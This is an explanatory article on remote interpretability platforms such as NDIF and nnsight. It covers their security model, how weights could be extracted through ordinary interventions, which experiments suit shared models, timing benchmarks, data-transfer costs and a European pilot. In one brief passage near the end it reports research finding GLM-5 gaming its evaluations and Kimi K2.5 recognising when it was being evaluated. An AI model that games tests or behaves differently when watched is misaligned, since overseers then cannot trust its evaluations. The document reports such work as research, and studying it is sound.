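Because nnsight now works from the researcher's source code, a request's format can no longer rule out harmful actions. NDIF has become more like Garçon in where the code runs and in what form. In the vLLM integration, for example, the component that runs the model also unpacks and runs the user's experiment.

NDIF's rules still differ from Garçon's. Its developer guide lists a whitelist of Python modules among its remote execution topics, which suggests that remote experiments can use only approved modules. With a whitelist, NDIF can still refuse code that would access files or the network, while users can write ordinary loops and conditions.

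A whitelist is harder to get right than a fixed list of operations. Under the published design, the developers had to check that each permitted operation was harmless. With Python, they also have to make sure that permitted code offers no indirect route to something forbidden, which is hard because Python objects often hold references to other parts of the program. Protection therefore depends on how well NDIF confines the code, for instance by limiting what its process can access. The arguments about activations and rows still hold for ordinary experiments, so users are no more likely than before to disturb each other by accident. But the published argument that a malicious user couldn't do so on purpose is now weaker.

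The guide also lists "hybrid execution" with a feature called `tracer.local()`. The name suggests that part of a remote experiment can run on the researcher's own computer, which would give the researcher some of the freedom of Petals but also add some of its network traffic. If so, nnsight now combines elements of all three designs, though most of the computation still runs on the shared server.

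### What NDIF protects

NDIF protects the shared model from lasting changes and tries to protect users from each other. It doesn't hide experiments from its operators, because their servers must receive the prompt and code to run them. NDIF loosely controls who may use each model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, users need permission from the model's provider, and the system enforces this because nnsight has to fetch the model's configuration from Hugging Face before it can build a request. If the provider requires users to accept a licence, Hugging Face withholds the files until they do.

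As described, this check runs on the researcher's side. Someone who got the configuration from a colleague might be able to build a valid request without the provider's approval, unless NDIF's server also checks. This matters little at present, because the same approval would let the person download the weights. NDIF's *Get Started* offers a free access key and describes all the hosted models as open for public use.

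It is less clear whether a user can get the weights themselves from NDIF, for instance by calling `.save()` on a parameter to receive its values. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that users cannot access parameters directly, but they also list weight updates among the experiments nnsight can express. Both can be true if remote users update only copies of the weights. The developer guide has a chapter on remote model parameters, so remote experiments can evidently involve parameters in some way.

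A copy of the model protects the original from changes, but it contains the same numbers, so anyone who can read the copy learns the weights. Garçon had a command, `get_parameter`, that returned any weights a researcher asked for. Petals gives out some weights by design, since a client that uses BLOOM keeps the 3.6 billion weights that turn tokens into vectors.

Even if NDIF refused to return parameters, a user could work many of them out. In the toy network from the beginning, the first step multiplies its two inputs by 3 and −1 and adds the results. A user who can't read those weights can set the inputs to 1 and 0 to get the first weight, 3, as the output, then set them to 0 and 1 to get the second, −1. Setting a module's input and saving its output are both ordinary interventions.

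The same method works on the linear modules that hold most of a language model's weights. A linear module computes Wx + b, where W is its table of weights and b is a fixed vector. An input of all zeros gives b, and an input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere gives column i of W plus b. Copying a module whose input has 4,096 numbers therefore takes 4,097 such inputs, and a researcher can send many of them in one batch. The result would be a nearly exact copy of the module, though rounding might change the last digits.

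Nobody has a reason to do this on NDIF, because downloading the weights from Hugging Face is easier, so NDIF's separation of users from the parameters isn't evidence that the platform would keep weights secret. In his 2024 memo, Bau treats secrecy as a separate problem and proposes contracts and limits on outgoing data for any closed models a future network might host.

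## Which experiments can be run remotely and which cannot

Whether an experiment suits a shared model depends mostly on what the server has to do. Copying out an activation adds little work to a run, while retraining all the weights takes a private copy of the model and several times its memory. The types of experiment below are listed roughly from least to most demanding.

### Reading activations

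To read activations, a researcher sends prompts and the names of places in the model. The server runs the model as usual and returns the values from those places. For the logit lens, the server also applies the model's final module to each layer's vector. If the server picks the top-scoring token, it returns one number per layer, or 126 numbers for one position in Llama 3.1 405B. If the researcher asks for all the scores, the server returns about 128,000 numbers per layer, one for each token in the vocabulary.

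A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true, from an activation. If it works on new statements, the activation contains that information in a form that is easy to extract, though the model may not use it. The server only has to return one vector per statement, and the researcher can train the probe on a laptop.

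Reading activations doesn't affect the model's later steps, so the model doesn't have to wait for it. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) presents DMI-Lib, a library that copies activations into a holding area in memory and exports them while the model keeps running. DMI-Lib slowed the model by less than 7%, and its delays were 2 to 15 times smaller than those of comparable tools. This approach wouldn't work for an intervention, because the model can't continue until it has the changed value.

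### Changing activations

In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activations at some layer to push the model towards a behaviour. A common way to make the vector is to average the model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. With an nnsight session, the server can compute the vector and apply it in the same request, so the researcher receives only the steered model's output text.

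Activation patching, as in the experiment with the Colosseum and the Louvre, needs a second prompt instead of a vector. The server can return a very small result, such as the difference between the scores of two possible answers.

Both methods use only forward passes and don't change the weights, so they suit a shared model well. However, a complete search requires many forward passes. In Llama 3.1 405B, a 40-token prompt has 5,040 combinations of layer and position, and the search would patch each one separately for many pairs of prompts.

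### A belief-tracking study on Llama 3.1 405B

The clearest published example of remote research is a patching study, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). Prakash, Shapira and colleagues studied how language models track what characters in a story believe, using a set of short stories they wrote called CausalToM. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know.

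The researchers suspected that the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, and uses these marks to find the drink when a question arrives, rather than carrying the drink's name forward through the story. They call this a lookback, because the model stores a reference and later looks back to the place it refers to.

They tested this with pairs of stories. The original story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was "coffee". The other story reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, and its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the prompt from the other story into the original. If that vector contained the name of the drink, the model should answer "tea". If it contained only a reference to the first drink, the model should retrieve the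 first drink in the original story and answer "beer".

In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, patching anywhere from layer 34 to layer 52 made the model answer "beer", while patching after layer 56 made it answer "tea". So the model apparently holds a reference in the middle layers and replaces it with the actual word a few layers later. The "beer" result is hard to explain in other ways, because a patch that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce that word so consistently.

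Prakash and colleagues ran the 70B model on two 80 GB GPUs of their own. Llama 3.1 405B would not have fit, because even at one byte per weight, the precision they used, its weights take up 405 GB and need at least six such GPUs. They therefore used NDIF to repeat the main patching experiments on this model, with 80 stories in each. They report that the 405B model uses the same mechanism as the 70B model.

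The larger model answered 88% of questions correctly when the characters couldn't see each other, and 97% when the story stated who could see whom. Most of the smaller models tested did much worse on at least one version, so the researchers had little reason to look inside those models for a working mechanism. However, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored above 90% on both, so the task did not require a very large model. The remote runs showed that a mechanism found in a model with 70 billion weights also appears in one with 405 billion.

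The 405B experiments clearly ran remotely, but the paper is unclear about where the 14B experiments ran. According to its reproducibility statement, they ran on the local GPUs, but the results appendix mentions NDIF for both models.

The researchers did not run several parts of the study on the 405B model. On the 70B model, they looked for the directions within each vector that carried the reference. They collected activations from 500 examples, split them into their main directions, trained a mask to select the ones that mattered, and patched only those. They skipped this step for the 405B model because of limited compute. They skipped it for the 14B model too, so the limit may have been their overall budget rather than anything specific to NDIF. They also used the 70B model to test the mechanism on BigToM, an existing set of stories.

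There is less evidence of other remote studies. NDIF counts 32 papers under "Research Using NDIF", but it invites authors to report work done with either nnsight or its own servers, and nnsight also runs locally. The count therefore doesn't show how much of the research used a remote model. Even in the belief-tracking study, most of the work was local. The project's 2026 abstract, *NDIF*, mentions research on how models represent concepts across languages and how they process sentences, but it doesn't separate remote from local runs either.

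*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) is a probable second case. Its acknowledgements include thanks to NDIF's engineers for help with "experimental infrastructure", which suggests that at least some of the work used NDIF's machines but doesn't show which part. In July 2025 NDIF published a tutorial that reproduces the paper's main figures with nnsight and NDIF. The tutorial is good evidence that a remote user can run such experiments, but not that the original researchers ran them remotely.

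### Gradients

Attribution patching is a way to avoid thousands of separate patches. Let a be an activation in the original run, a* the same activation in a second run, and m some measure of the output, such as the score of the correct answer. Activation patching finds the change in m exactly, by running the model with a* in place of a. Attribution patching estimates it from the gradient:

m(a*) − m(a) ≈ (a* − a) · ∂m/∂a

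The first forward pass gives every a, the second gives every a*, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Three passes therefore produce estimates for all 5,040 combinations in the earlier example. In the toy network from the first section, replacing the activation 5 with 10 gives an estimate of (10 − 5) × 0.5 = 2.5, which is exact because the remaining step is linear. In a language model the estimate can be poor when the two activations are far apart, so researchers use the estimates to find promising places and then run the actual patches there.

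Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include a sample function for the remote part of this method. The researcher supplies a list of modules and a batch of prompts with their correct answers. The server runs the model forward, measures how little probability it assigned to those answers, runs a backward pass, and returns the activations and gradients of every listed module. The researcher's computer then keeps only one token position. The server could return less data by picking the position itself, and less still by also doing the multiplication and returning one number for each place in the model.

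Computing gradients takes more memory than patching, because the server has to keep many intermediate values until the backward pass has used them. It also requires software that can run a backward pass. Programs that specialise in generating text, such as vLLM, usually can't, so a platform built only on one of them would offer reading, patching and steering but not attribution patching.

### Training small added parts

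To train a small added part, such as an adapter or a probe, a researcher sends its code and the training data in one session, and the server returns only the part's trained weights.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote a remote LoRA sample for Llama-3.1-70B. Its adapter takes the 8,192 numbers that enter one module of the last layer, reduces them to four, expands those to 8,192 and adds the result to the module's output. The adapter has two tables of 8,192 × 4 weights each, 65,536 in total, or about one weight for every million in the model. The second table starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes that table.

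The sample is an easy case. The task is to learn a single word, and the adapter is in the last layer, so the gradients pass back through almost none of the model. An adapter near the input would need them to pass through all 80 layers. The code also sets the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 3. This is more than a thousand times the usual values for adapters and is unsuitable when the adapter's quality matters.

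The paper's second sample of training code trains a probe on Llama-3.1-405B to predict the second layer's output from the first layer's. The code goes through five words of training data 50 times in batches of two, for a total of 150 passes. It sets the probe's input size to 4,096, the vector length in the 8B model. Vectors in the 405B model have 16,384 numbers, so the code as printed would stop with a shape mismatch error. The paper offers it only as an illustration of what remote training "might look like" and reports no results for it.

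The two samples show that nnsight can express remote training, but not whether a long run on a shared 405B model would work or how long it would take. Such training loops have been simpler to write since June 2025, when NDIF pre-released nnsight 0.5, which removed proxies.

The size of the new part also matters. A probe that makes a yes-or-no classification of a vector in the 405B model has 16,385 weights, including one constant. The probe in the sample predicts a whole vector, so with the right dimensions it would have 268 million weights and take up more than a gigabyte at four bytes per weight.

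Sparse autoencoders are much larger still. One with eight features for every number in the 405B model's vectors would have 131,072 features and about 4.3 billion weights, which take up 8.6 GB at two bytes each. A researcher could use a trained autoencoder remotely to see which features a prompt activates, or to change a feature and let the model continue. But uploading 8.6 GB with every request would be impractical, so the server would have to store the autoencoder.

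Training an autoencoder is harder, because researchers usually need activations from hundreds of millions of tokens or more. Sending them all to the researcher is impractical, so the training would have to run where the model is hosted. nnsight can express such a job, but it might occupy a shared model for days, and NDIF describes its service as suited to tasks that may last only a fraction of a second. A research group that wants a new autoencoder for a large model would do better to reserve its own GPUs or ask the platform's operator to run the job separately.

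### Temporary weight edits

Some experiments test the effect of changing a few weights, for instance to alter a fact the model has learned. Users can run most of these experiments without their own copy of the weights, because changing activations can produce the same result.

Suppose a linear module multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, and the researcher wants to add ΔW to that table. Since

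(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

the researcher can leave W as it is, compute ΔWx from the module's input, and add it to the module's output. The model then behaves as if its weights had changed, apart from rounding, and nobody else notices. The edit has to apply at every token, including the ones that the model generates, or it won't match a real change to the weights.

How practical it is to edit weights remotely depends on the size of the edit. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each feed-forward weight matrix has 8,192 × 28,672 entries, or about 235 million. Sending an arbitrary change to every entry would take about 470 MB at two bytes each. However, many editing methods use a rank-one change, which is the product of a column of 8,192 numbers and a row of 28,672, so the user has to send only 36,864 numbers.

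To study the weights themselves, Prakash and colleagues compared the weight tables of attention heads, which move information between tokens, with the directions that carried the references in their stories. They report this only for the 70B model. A remote platform adds little to this kind of work as long as the weights are public, because researchers can download the files for the relevant layers and compare the tables without running the model.

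### Tools with a fixed menu

Some hosted tools let people study a model's internals without writing code. Neuronpedia (2026) is an open-source platform with a website for exploring, visualising and steering models. Its steering page lets a user strengthen or weaken a feature that a sparse autoencoder has found and compare the model's replies. Another tool, Circuit Tracer, draws a diagram of how features influenced one another in producing a particular output.

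Neuronpedia also hosts newer tools from recent research papers, including the Jacobian Lens (credited on the site to Gurnee and colleagues) and Natural Language Autoencoders (credited to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues). Readers of those papers can try the methods in a browser within minutes, whereas reproducing them from the code could take days.

NDIF has a similar tool called Workbench, which runs experiments from a browser on the models NDIF hosts. The *NDIF* abstract recommends it for quick exploration and teaching.

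Users of these tools are limited to what somebody has already prepared. They can steer a feature only if someone has trained an autoencoder for that layer of that model. Most original research also needs an operation or a measurement that the tools don't offer. In the belief-tracking study, the researchers built matched pairs of stories, patched one token at every layer, and counted how often the model answered with a word that was correct in neither story. A page for patching might let a user try one pair by hand, but repeating it for 80 pairs at every layer, with that unusual scoring, takes a program.

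Users who reach these limits can move to other tools gradually. Neuronpedia offers data exports and an API, and in August 2026 it introduced interp-engine, which it describes as a fast and standardised engine for interpretability. Workbench users can continue working with the same models in nnsight.

### What fits badly or not at all

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so two users can't do it on the same copy of a model. It also takes far more memory than running the model. With Adam, a common training algorithm, a typical set-up needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, their gradients and Adam's records. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 6.5 TB, eight times what the model needs to run at two bytes per weight. A computing centre could offer full fine-tuning as a separate service, but users would no longer be sharing a loaded model.

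Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, can be studied remotely only in part. Researchers can find out when a mechanism appeared by comparing checkpoints saved during training, which NDIF now loads on request. This requires the model's developers to have published the checkpoints, as they have for the Pythia family. Finding out how a model would have turned out with different data requires training another model.

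Some experiments depend on low-level code that a user of a shared server can't change. For example, researchers often want to read or change a transformer's attention probabilities, which describe how much each token draws on each earlier one. Flash Attention saves time and memory by computing these probabilities in small blocks on the GPU without storing the full table. nnsight works with values that pass between steps of PyTorch code, so it can't access the probabilities when the server uses Flash Attention.

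*nnterp* (2025) lists this as a limitation inherited from nnsight. The nnterp library gives 21 families of models the same module names, so researchers can use one script for all of them. Researchers can avoid the problem on their own machines by loading the model with a slower form of attention that stores the full table, but on a shared server the operator chooses the form of attention for everyone. In November 2025, nnterp's developers were still exploring how to support remote runs on NDIF, so some of its features may not have worked there at the time.

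Testing changes to the serving software itself, such as a new GPU routine or a different way of storing weights, also requires control of the machine. Precise measurements of speed or energy use require a machine with no other users.

Finally, a user can study only the models that the service can load. The biggest model on NDIF's home page has 405 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models are now bigger than that. The developers of *vLLM Lens*, a tool for reading and changing activations in models that run on vLLM, wanted to study GLM-5, with 750 billion weights, and Kimi K2.5, with a trillion. They found that other tools didn't support these models, couldn't spread a model over several machines, or ran far too slowly. They had their own tool to promote, though they concede that nnsight is more flexible, and their complaint was about tools in general, not NDIF's service.

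Their reason for wanting such large models is good, though. They cite 2026 research by Read and colleagues that found GLM-5 gaming its evaluations and Kimi K2.5 recognising when it was being evaluated, but did not find the same behaviour in smaller models. If a behaviour appears only in a model that the platform doesn't host, researchers can't study it there, however flexible nnsight is.

Closed models are out of reach for the same reason. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a researcher's attempt to repeat a result from Anthropic's Claude models. The test uses ordinary steering to add a vector for some concept to the model's activations, then checks whether the model can report the concept. Llama failed in all 400 trials. The explanation might be Llama's size or the way Meta trained it, but the researcher leans towards something specific to Anthropic's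 training. A commenter on the post observed that the decisive experiment would have to use Claude, and that "only someone at Anthropic could run it".

The table applies to a platform like NDIF that hosts open-weight models.

| Experiment | Access needed | Remote feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Read activations, apply the final module | Good |
| Linear probe | Read activations | Good; the researcher can train the probe locally |
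| Activation patching | Read and change activations | Good; Prakash and colleagues did it on a 405B model |
| Steering | Change activations, at every new token if the model generates text | Good |
| Attribution patching | Read activations and gradients | Good if the server supports backward passes |
| LoRA adapter | Gradients, new weights, many passes in one session | Possible; the published sample has no results |
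| Existing sparse autoencoder | Read and change activations | Good if the server already stores the autoencoder |
| New sparse autoencoder | Activations from a very large amount of text | Poor; better as a separate long job |
| Temporary weight edit | Change a module's output, or a private copy of its weights | Good for small or rank-one edits |
| Analysis of weight tables | Read the weights | Unnecessary while the weights are public |
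| Attention probabilities | A form of attention that stores them | Depends on how the operator loads the model |
| Comparison of checkpoints | Read or change activations in each checkpoint | Good if the developer has published them |
| Full fine-tuning | A private copy of all weights and about eight times the memory | Not on a shared copy |
| Pretraining with different data | A new training run | None |
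| New GPU routines or serving software | Control of the machine | None |
| Closed models | The developer's cooperation | None on NDIF |

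## Speed: loading, network transfer and queues

Most experiments that suit a shared model are short runs that the researcher repeats many times. NDIF users don't have to wait for a large model to load, but every request has to cross a network and go through a queue on the server. Whether a remote experiment is faster than a local one depends on the number of runs and how much data each run sends back.

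### Loading time and time per run

In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed loading and running separately for an activation patching task. Each run processed one batch of 32 sentences from a standard test called indirect object identification. A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They took 128 measurements in each condition.

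The local runs and the NDIF server used the same hardware, a single computing node with four Nvidia H100 GPUs of about 80 GB each, so any difference comes mainly from keeping the model loaded and reaching it over a network. During setup, a local user has to load the weights into memory, while a remote user only has to prepare the placeholder model. Most of the tests used OPT, a family of open models from Meta.

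For OPT-66B, which has 66 billion weights, setup took 23.7 seconds locally and 0.42 seconds remotely. Each run then took 1.89 seconds locally and 2.74 seconds remotely. The remote user therefore starts about 23.3 seconds ahead and loses 0.85 seconds with every run, so the local user catches up after about 27 runs. In general, the break-even number of runs is

N = (local setup − remote setup) / (remote run − local run)

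The table gives the measured times in seconds. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Setup, local | Setup, NDIF | Run, local | Run, NDIF | Extra time per run | Break-even runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| OPT-350M | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 4 |
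| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 11 |
| OPT-13B | 5.97 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 16 |
| OPT-30B | 11.34 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 1.30 | 0.38 | 29 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 | 0.85 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 | 0.38 | 114 |

Llama-3.1-70B is only slightly larger than OPT-66B, but its break-even number is four times as high because it took longer to load and lost less time per run. The figure of 114 is uncertain because it depends on a small difference between two noisy measurements. Given the spread reported in the paper, it could be between about 85 and 175.

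Even 114 runs is not many for a patching study, which may need thousands. But with a large model, working remotely past the break-even point adds little time. A thousand runs on Llama-3.1-70B would take about 34 minutes locally and 40 minutes remotely. On Llama-3.1-8B they would take less than 6 minutes locally and almost 17 minutes remotely, so a researcher with a suitable GPU is probably better off running the smaller model locally.

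These figures assume that every run is a separate request. An nnsight session sends many runs as one request, so the network delay might occur only once. A thousand runs on Llama-3.1-70B would then take about as long remotely as locally. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues didn't time sessions, though, and a session that long would occupy the shared model for half an hour.

The nnsight library itself adds little time. On the same node, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens, which only work locally. All four took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds to patch Llama-3.1-8B. TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load the model, compared with 4.5 to 6 seconds for the others, probably because it first converts the weights to a standard format. For a TransformerLens user, the break-even number for this model would therefore be about 30 instead of 8. TransformerLens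 was also nearly three times slower than the others at patching GPT2-XL, but the paper's text describes the patching times as comparable without mentioning this exception.

### Two claims about the overhead

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote execution adds a roughly constant delay whatever the model's size. Their OPT timings support this up to 30 billion weights. The largest model in that range is 240 times the size of the smallest, but the delay stays between 0.29 and 0.56 seconds and shows no upward trend. At 66 billion weights, it jumps to 0.85 seconds. Size alone can't explain the jump, because the delay for Llama-3.1-70B was only 0.38 seconds per run, less than for Llama-3.1-8B. The cause might be network conditions during the test or the way the server split OPT-66B across GPUs. It seems safest to expect a delay of about half a second, and sometimes nearly a second.

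They also write that remote execution improves runtime for models with 3 billion weights or more. This is hard to see in their table, where setup was faster on NDIF at every model size but each run was slower. For setup plus one run, NDIF is faster from 1.3 billion weights upwards (1.04 seconds against 1.31 at that size), and the two smallest models are close to a tie. A threshold near 3 billion would fit a researcher who loads a model and runs it two to four times. With 20 runs, the threshold would be somewhere between 13 and 30 billion.

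Running remotely slowed small models far more than large ones. A remote run took 19% longer than a local one on Llama-3.1-70B and 45% longer on OPT-66B, but three times as long on Llama-3.1-8B and about 26 times as long on OPT-125M. On their project page, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the overhead for large models as minimal, which is fair for Llama-3.1-70B but less fair for OPT-66B.

### What the timings leave out

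The local user in this comparison already has a node with four H100s. The break-even number doesn't apply to researchers without such hardware, because they don't have the option of running locally.

The weights were evidently also on the node's own storage before timing began. At two bytes per weight, OPT-66B takes up 132 GB, so loading it in 23.7 seconds means reading more than 5 GB per second. Downloading the same files at 60 MB per second would take about 37 minutes. A researcher has to download each model only once if there is room to keep the files, but a remote user never has to download it.

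The model has to be loaded again whenever the program restarts. A researcher who keeps it in memory all day waits the 23.7 seconds only once, but the GPUs sit idle while they read results or write code. If they release the GPUs, they have to load the model again later, and on a shared university cluster they may first have to wait for a free node. The break-even number therefore applies to each load, not to a whole project.

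Faster storage would remove only part of the local setup time for a researcher who uses the serving program vLLM. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) divides vLLM's start-up into six steps and finds that the CPU, not the GPU, limits the speed of most of the work. Users of a platform that keeps its models running don't have to wait for any of these steps.

### Waiting behind other users

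The benchmark also leaves out the queue. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues studied this in a separate load test, simulating between 1 and 100 people using Llama-3.1-8B at the same time on a single 48 GB GPU. Each simulated user sent a prompt that repeated the word "hello" up to 24 times and asked for the output of one randomly chosen layer. The median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, and response times became more variable.

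If a server handles one request at a time and N users each keep one request in the queue, a new request should take about N × s seconds to come back, where s is the number of seconds the server needs for each request. If each request took 0.1 seconds, ten users would each wait about one second, and a hundred users would each wait about ten seconds.

The test shows that the server could handle many tiny requests, none for more than about 0.2 MB of data, but a real user might send a much larger job, such as a long training loop. On Llama-3.1-70B, where a run takes about two seconds, a researcher would wait 20 seconds behind ten single runs but more than half an hour behind one session of a thousand runs. Whenever the service is busy, the queue is likely to delay users far more than the half-second of network overhead does. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give no waiting times from ordinary use,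 so it is unclear how often this happens.

The published test code also has a small flaw. It records the elapsed time even if a request fails, so a failed request would count as a response. The paper doesn't report how many requests failed, if any.

Running several users' requests in one pass, as NDIF's developers had planned, would shorten the queue. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an idea of the possible gain in speed. In its test, the open model Qwen3-8B answered 256 school-level maths problems with three software set-ups. It produced 24.1 tokens per second when it took the problems one at a time, 653.5 in batches of 32, and 13,392.5 with vLLM. The test compared complete set-ups, so it can't show which feature of vLLM made it faster. It also included no interventions, which would slow the vLLM set-up down.

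NDIF's users can already get much of the benefit of batching by sending many sentences in one request, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues did with 32 sentences. Combining requests from different users would mainly help when people send one or two sentences at a time, as they tend to do while exploring.

### Newer measurements

The 2024 timings appear to be the only published ones for NDIF's remote service. Since then, NDIF has moved to nodes with H200 and A40 GPUs on Delta, a system at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and NNsight has stopped recording graphs, so the exact timings have probably changed. The trade-off should still hold, because remote users still avoid loading the model and each request still adds some delay.

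More recent tests compare software on hardware that the researcher controls. *vLLM Lens* reports a test that generated 1,000 responses with OPT-30B on one GPU and extracted the activations of every token at one layer. The vLLM Lens tool was 8.1 times faster than the standard Hugging Face library, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight 0.6.3, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. Extracting the activations made it about 20% slower than vLLM alone.

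The developers ran these tests on the same cluster they had used to tune their own tool, which they acknowledge may favour it. They also tested a development version of nnsight, which matched their tool's speed on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four, so the tenfold gap was largely a problem with one release. They did not test nnsight's remote execution.

They also timed their tool running three lie-detection probes on 371 examples, using nodes with four H100s each. This took just under two minutes for the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 on one node, and 4 minutes 26 seconds on four nodes for the trillion-weight Kimi K2.5, which is too large for a single node. These times don't show how long patching runs would take, but they suggest that a service could give quick answers about the largest open models if its software used the GPUs well.

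Newer work shows that the serving software can affect speed more than the network does. Two tools on the same GPU differed tenfold in speed, while the network added 19% to the time of a run on Llama-3.1-70B. *OrigaMI* (2026) describes a serving system designed for interpretability and notes that an interpretability program can sometimes reuse activations the model already computes while answering a user, which saves a separate pass. The time saved depends on how the serving engine exposes the activations and where it runs the researcher's calculation.

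### Sending activations over the network

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, where the researcher's own computer makes any changes to the activations between blocks of layers. They ran private copies of both systems on a server with one 49 GB GPU and connected to it at about 60 MB per second.

The first test of Petals and NDIF ran the model without any intervention. Petals received the prompt as vectors and sent back the final layer's vectors. NDIF could have returned only the predicted token, but it returned the same vectors to make the comparison fair, and the two systems performed about equally well. For activation patching, Petals had to send one layer's vectors to the researcher's computer and back, while NDIF returned only the difference between the scores of the two possible answers. NDIF was much faster at this task.

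A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each of the 32 sentences has 16 tokens and the model is Llama-3.1-70B, whose vectors each contain 8,192 two-byte numbers. One layer's vectors then total 8.4 MB and take 0.14 seconds to cross the link without compression. Petals transfers that amount twice in the ordinary run and four times in the patching run, while NDIF returns 32 scores, about a hundred bytes. The test used one server, so Petals avoided the extra transfers between volunteers' machines that it would normally need.

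With more text, the amount of data quickly becomes impractical. In Llama-3.1-70B, one token's vector at one layer takes about 16 KB (8,192 values × 2 bytes = 16,384 bytes), and the model has 80 layers. The following table assumes 25,000 prompts of 40 tokens each (a million tokens in total) and the same speed of 60 MB per second.

| What the server returns | Size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| One score per prompt (four bytes) | 100 KB | 0.002 seconds |
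| One layer, last token of each prompt | 410 MB | 7 seconds |
| One layer, every token | 16.4 GB | 4.6 minutes |
| Scores for the whole vocabulary, every token | 257 GB | 71 minutes |
| All 80 layers, every token | 1.3 TB | 6.1 hours |

Saving the scores for the whole vocabulary is an easy mistake to make, because one short line of code saves the model's complete output. For each token, these scores take up almost 16 times as much space as a layer's vector.

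Llama-3.1-70B would take about 65 minutes to compute activations for a million tokens at the pace of the patching benchmark, again assuming 16 tokens per sentence. Transferring one layer's activations would add 7% to that time, which most researchers could accept. Transferring all 80 layers would take more than five times as long as the computation. A better-tuned server would process the text much faster, and then even one layer's activations might take longer to send than to compute.

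A faster connection than the one in the Petals test would shorten the download considerably. At 10 gigabits per second, which some universities have, all 80 layers would arrive in about 18 minutes. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, they would take 29 hours. The researcher would need 1.3 TB of free disk space in either case. Slow transfers were also a problem for users of the European pilot, where some downloads of activation data took around 30 minutes.

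Storing every activation takes a lot of resources, even on a fast network. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes early methods for GPT-2 that logged activations extensively, and reports that this becomes impractical for larger models.

Researchers who need the activations themselves can avoid fetching them twice. lmprobe, an independent tool for training probes, can extract activations through NDIF and keep a copy on the researcher's computer. It contacts the server only for prompts whose activations it hasn't already saved. Its documentation also recommends smaller batches for remote work because of network delays.

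Moving the server closer to the researcher would barely speed up a large transfer. If the round trip for a short message fell from 50 milliseconds to 10, the six-hour transfer would finish 0.04 seconds sooner. Calculating one score per prompt on the server would cut the transfer from 1.3 TB to 100 KB.

Delay matters more when the model has to stop and wait for an answer. *OrigaMI* gives the example of conditional steering, in which the system compares an activation with a stored vector and, if the condition holds, adds another vector at a later layer to make the model refuse a request. If this check ran on the researcher's computer for every new token, a round trip of 50 milliseconds would add at least 25 seconds to a 500-token answer, and a round trip of 10 milliseconds would add at least 5 seconds. If the server makes the comparison, the model doesn't have to wait for the network between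 tokens.

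## What using and running such a platform is like

The published timings come from tests under controlled conditions. In ordinary use, researchers also lose time to frozen servers, unclear error messages and models that aren't loaded. The fullest account of these problems comes from eDIF, the six-week European pilot that Heithoff and colleagues ran in Ansbach in 2025.

### The European pilot

The Ansbach team ran eDIF within a Master's programme, with technical advice from NDIF. They advertised it by email and on Discord, received 29 applications and chose 16 researchers from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Austria and France. They looked for people who already worked on interpretability, needed a lot of computing power and had planned experiments that would fit on the server. Participants paid nothing. They received a notebook with step-by-step instructions for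 setting up access, as well as two worked examples, one of which investigated gender bias in a model's answers.

Three models used all eight of the server's 48 GB GPUs: GPT-2 small and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained to imitate it) with 8 billion and 70.6 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, their weights take up about 157 GB, or 41% of the server's 384 GB. Experiments needed some of the rest, but much of it probably went unused because two models couldn't share a GPU. The team had to find out by trial and error how many GPUs each model needed, and could add a model only by removing another. Participants asked for more models, including the Qwen and Gemma 3 families, and for a way to switch models during a session.

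Participants mostly used activation patching and the logit lens. They worked mainly on GPT-2 and the 8-billion-weight model, and only occasionally on the 70-billion-weight model. This is a little awkward for a platform meant to provide access to large models, since GPT-2 small runs on a laptop and a model with 8 billion weights fits on a good consumer GPU. Perhaps six weeks only gave participants time to try methods on small models, or perhaps the occasional crashes of models split across GPUs discouraged them from using larger ones.

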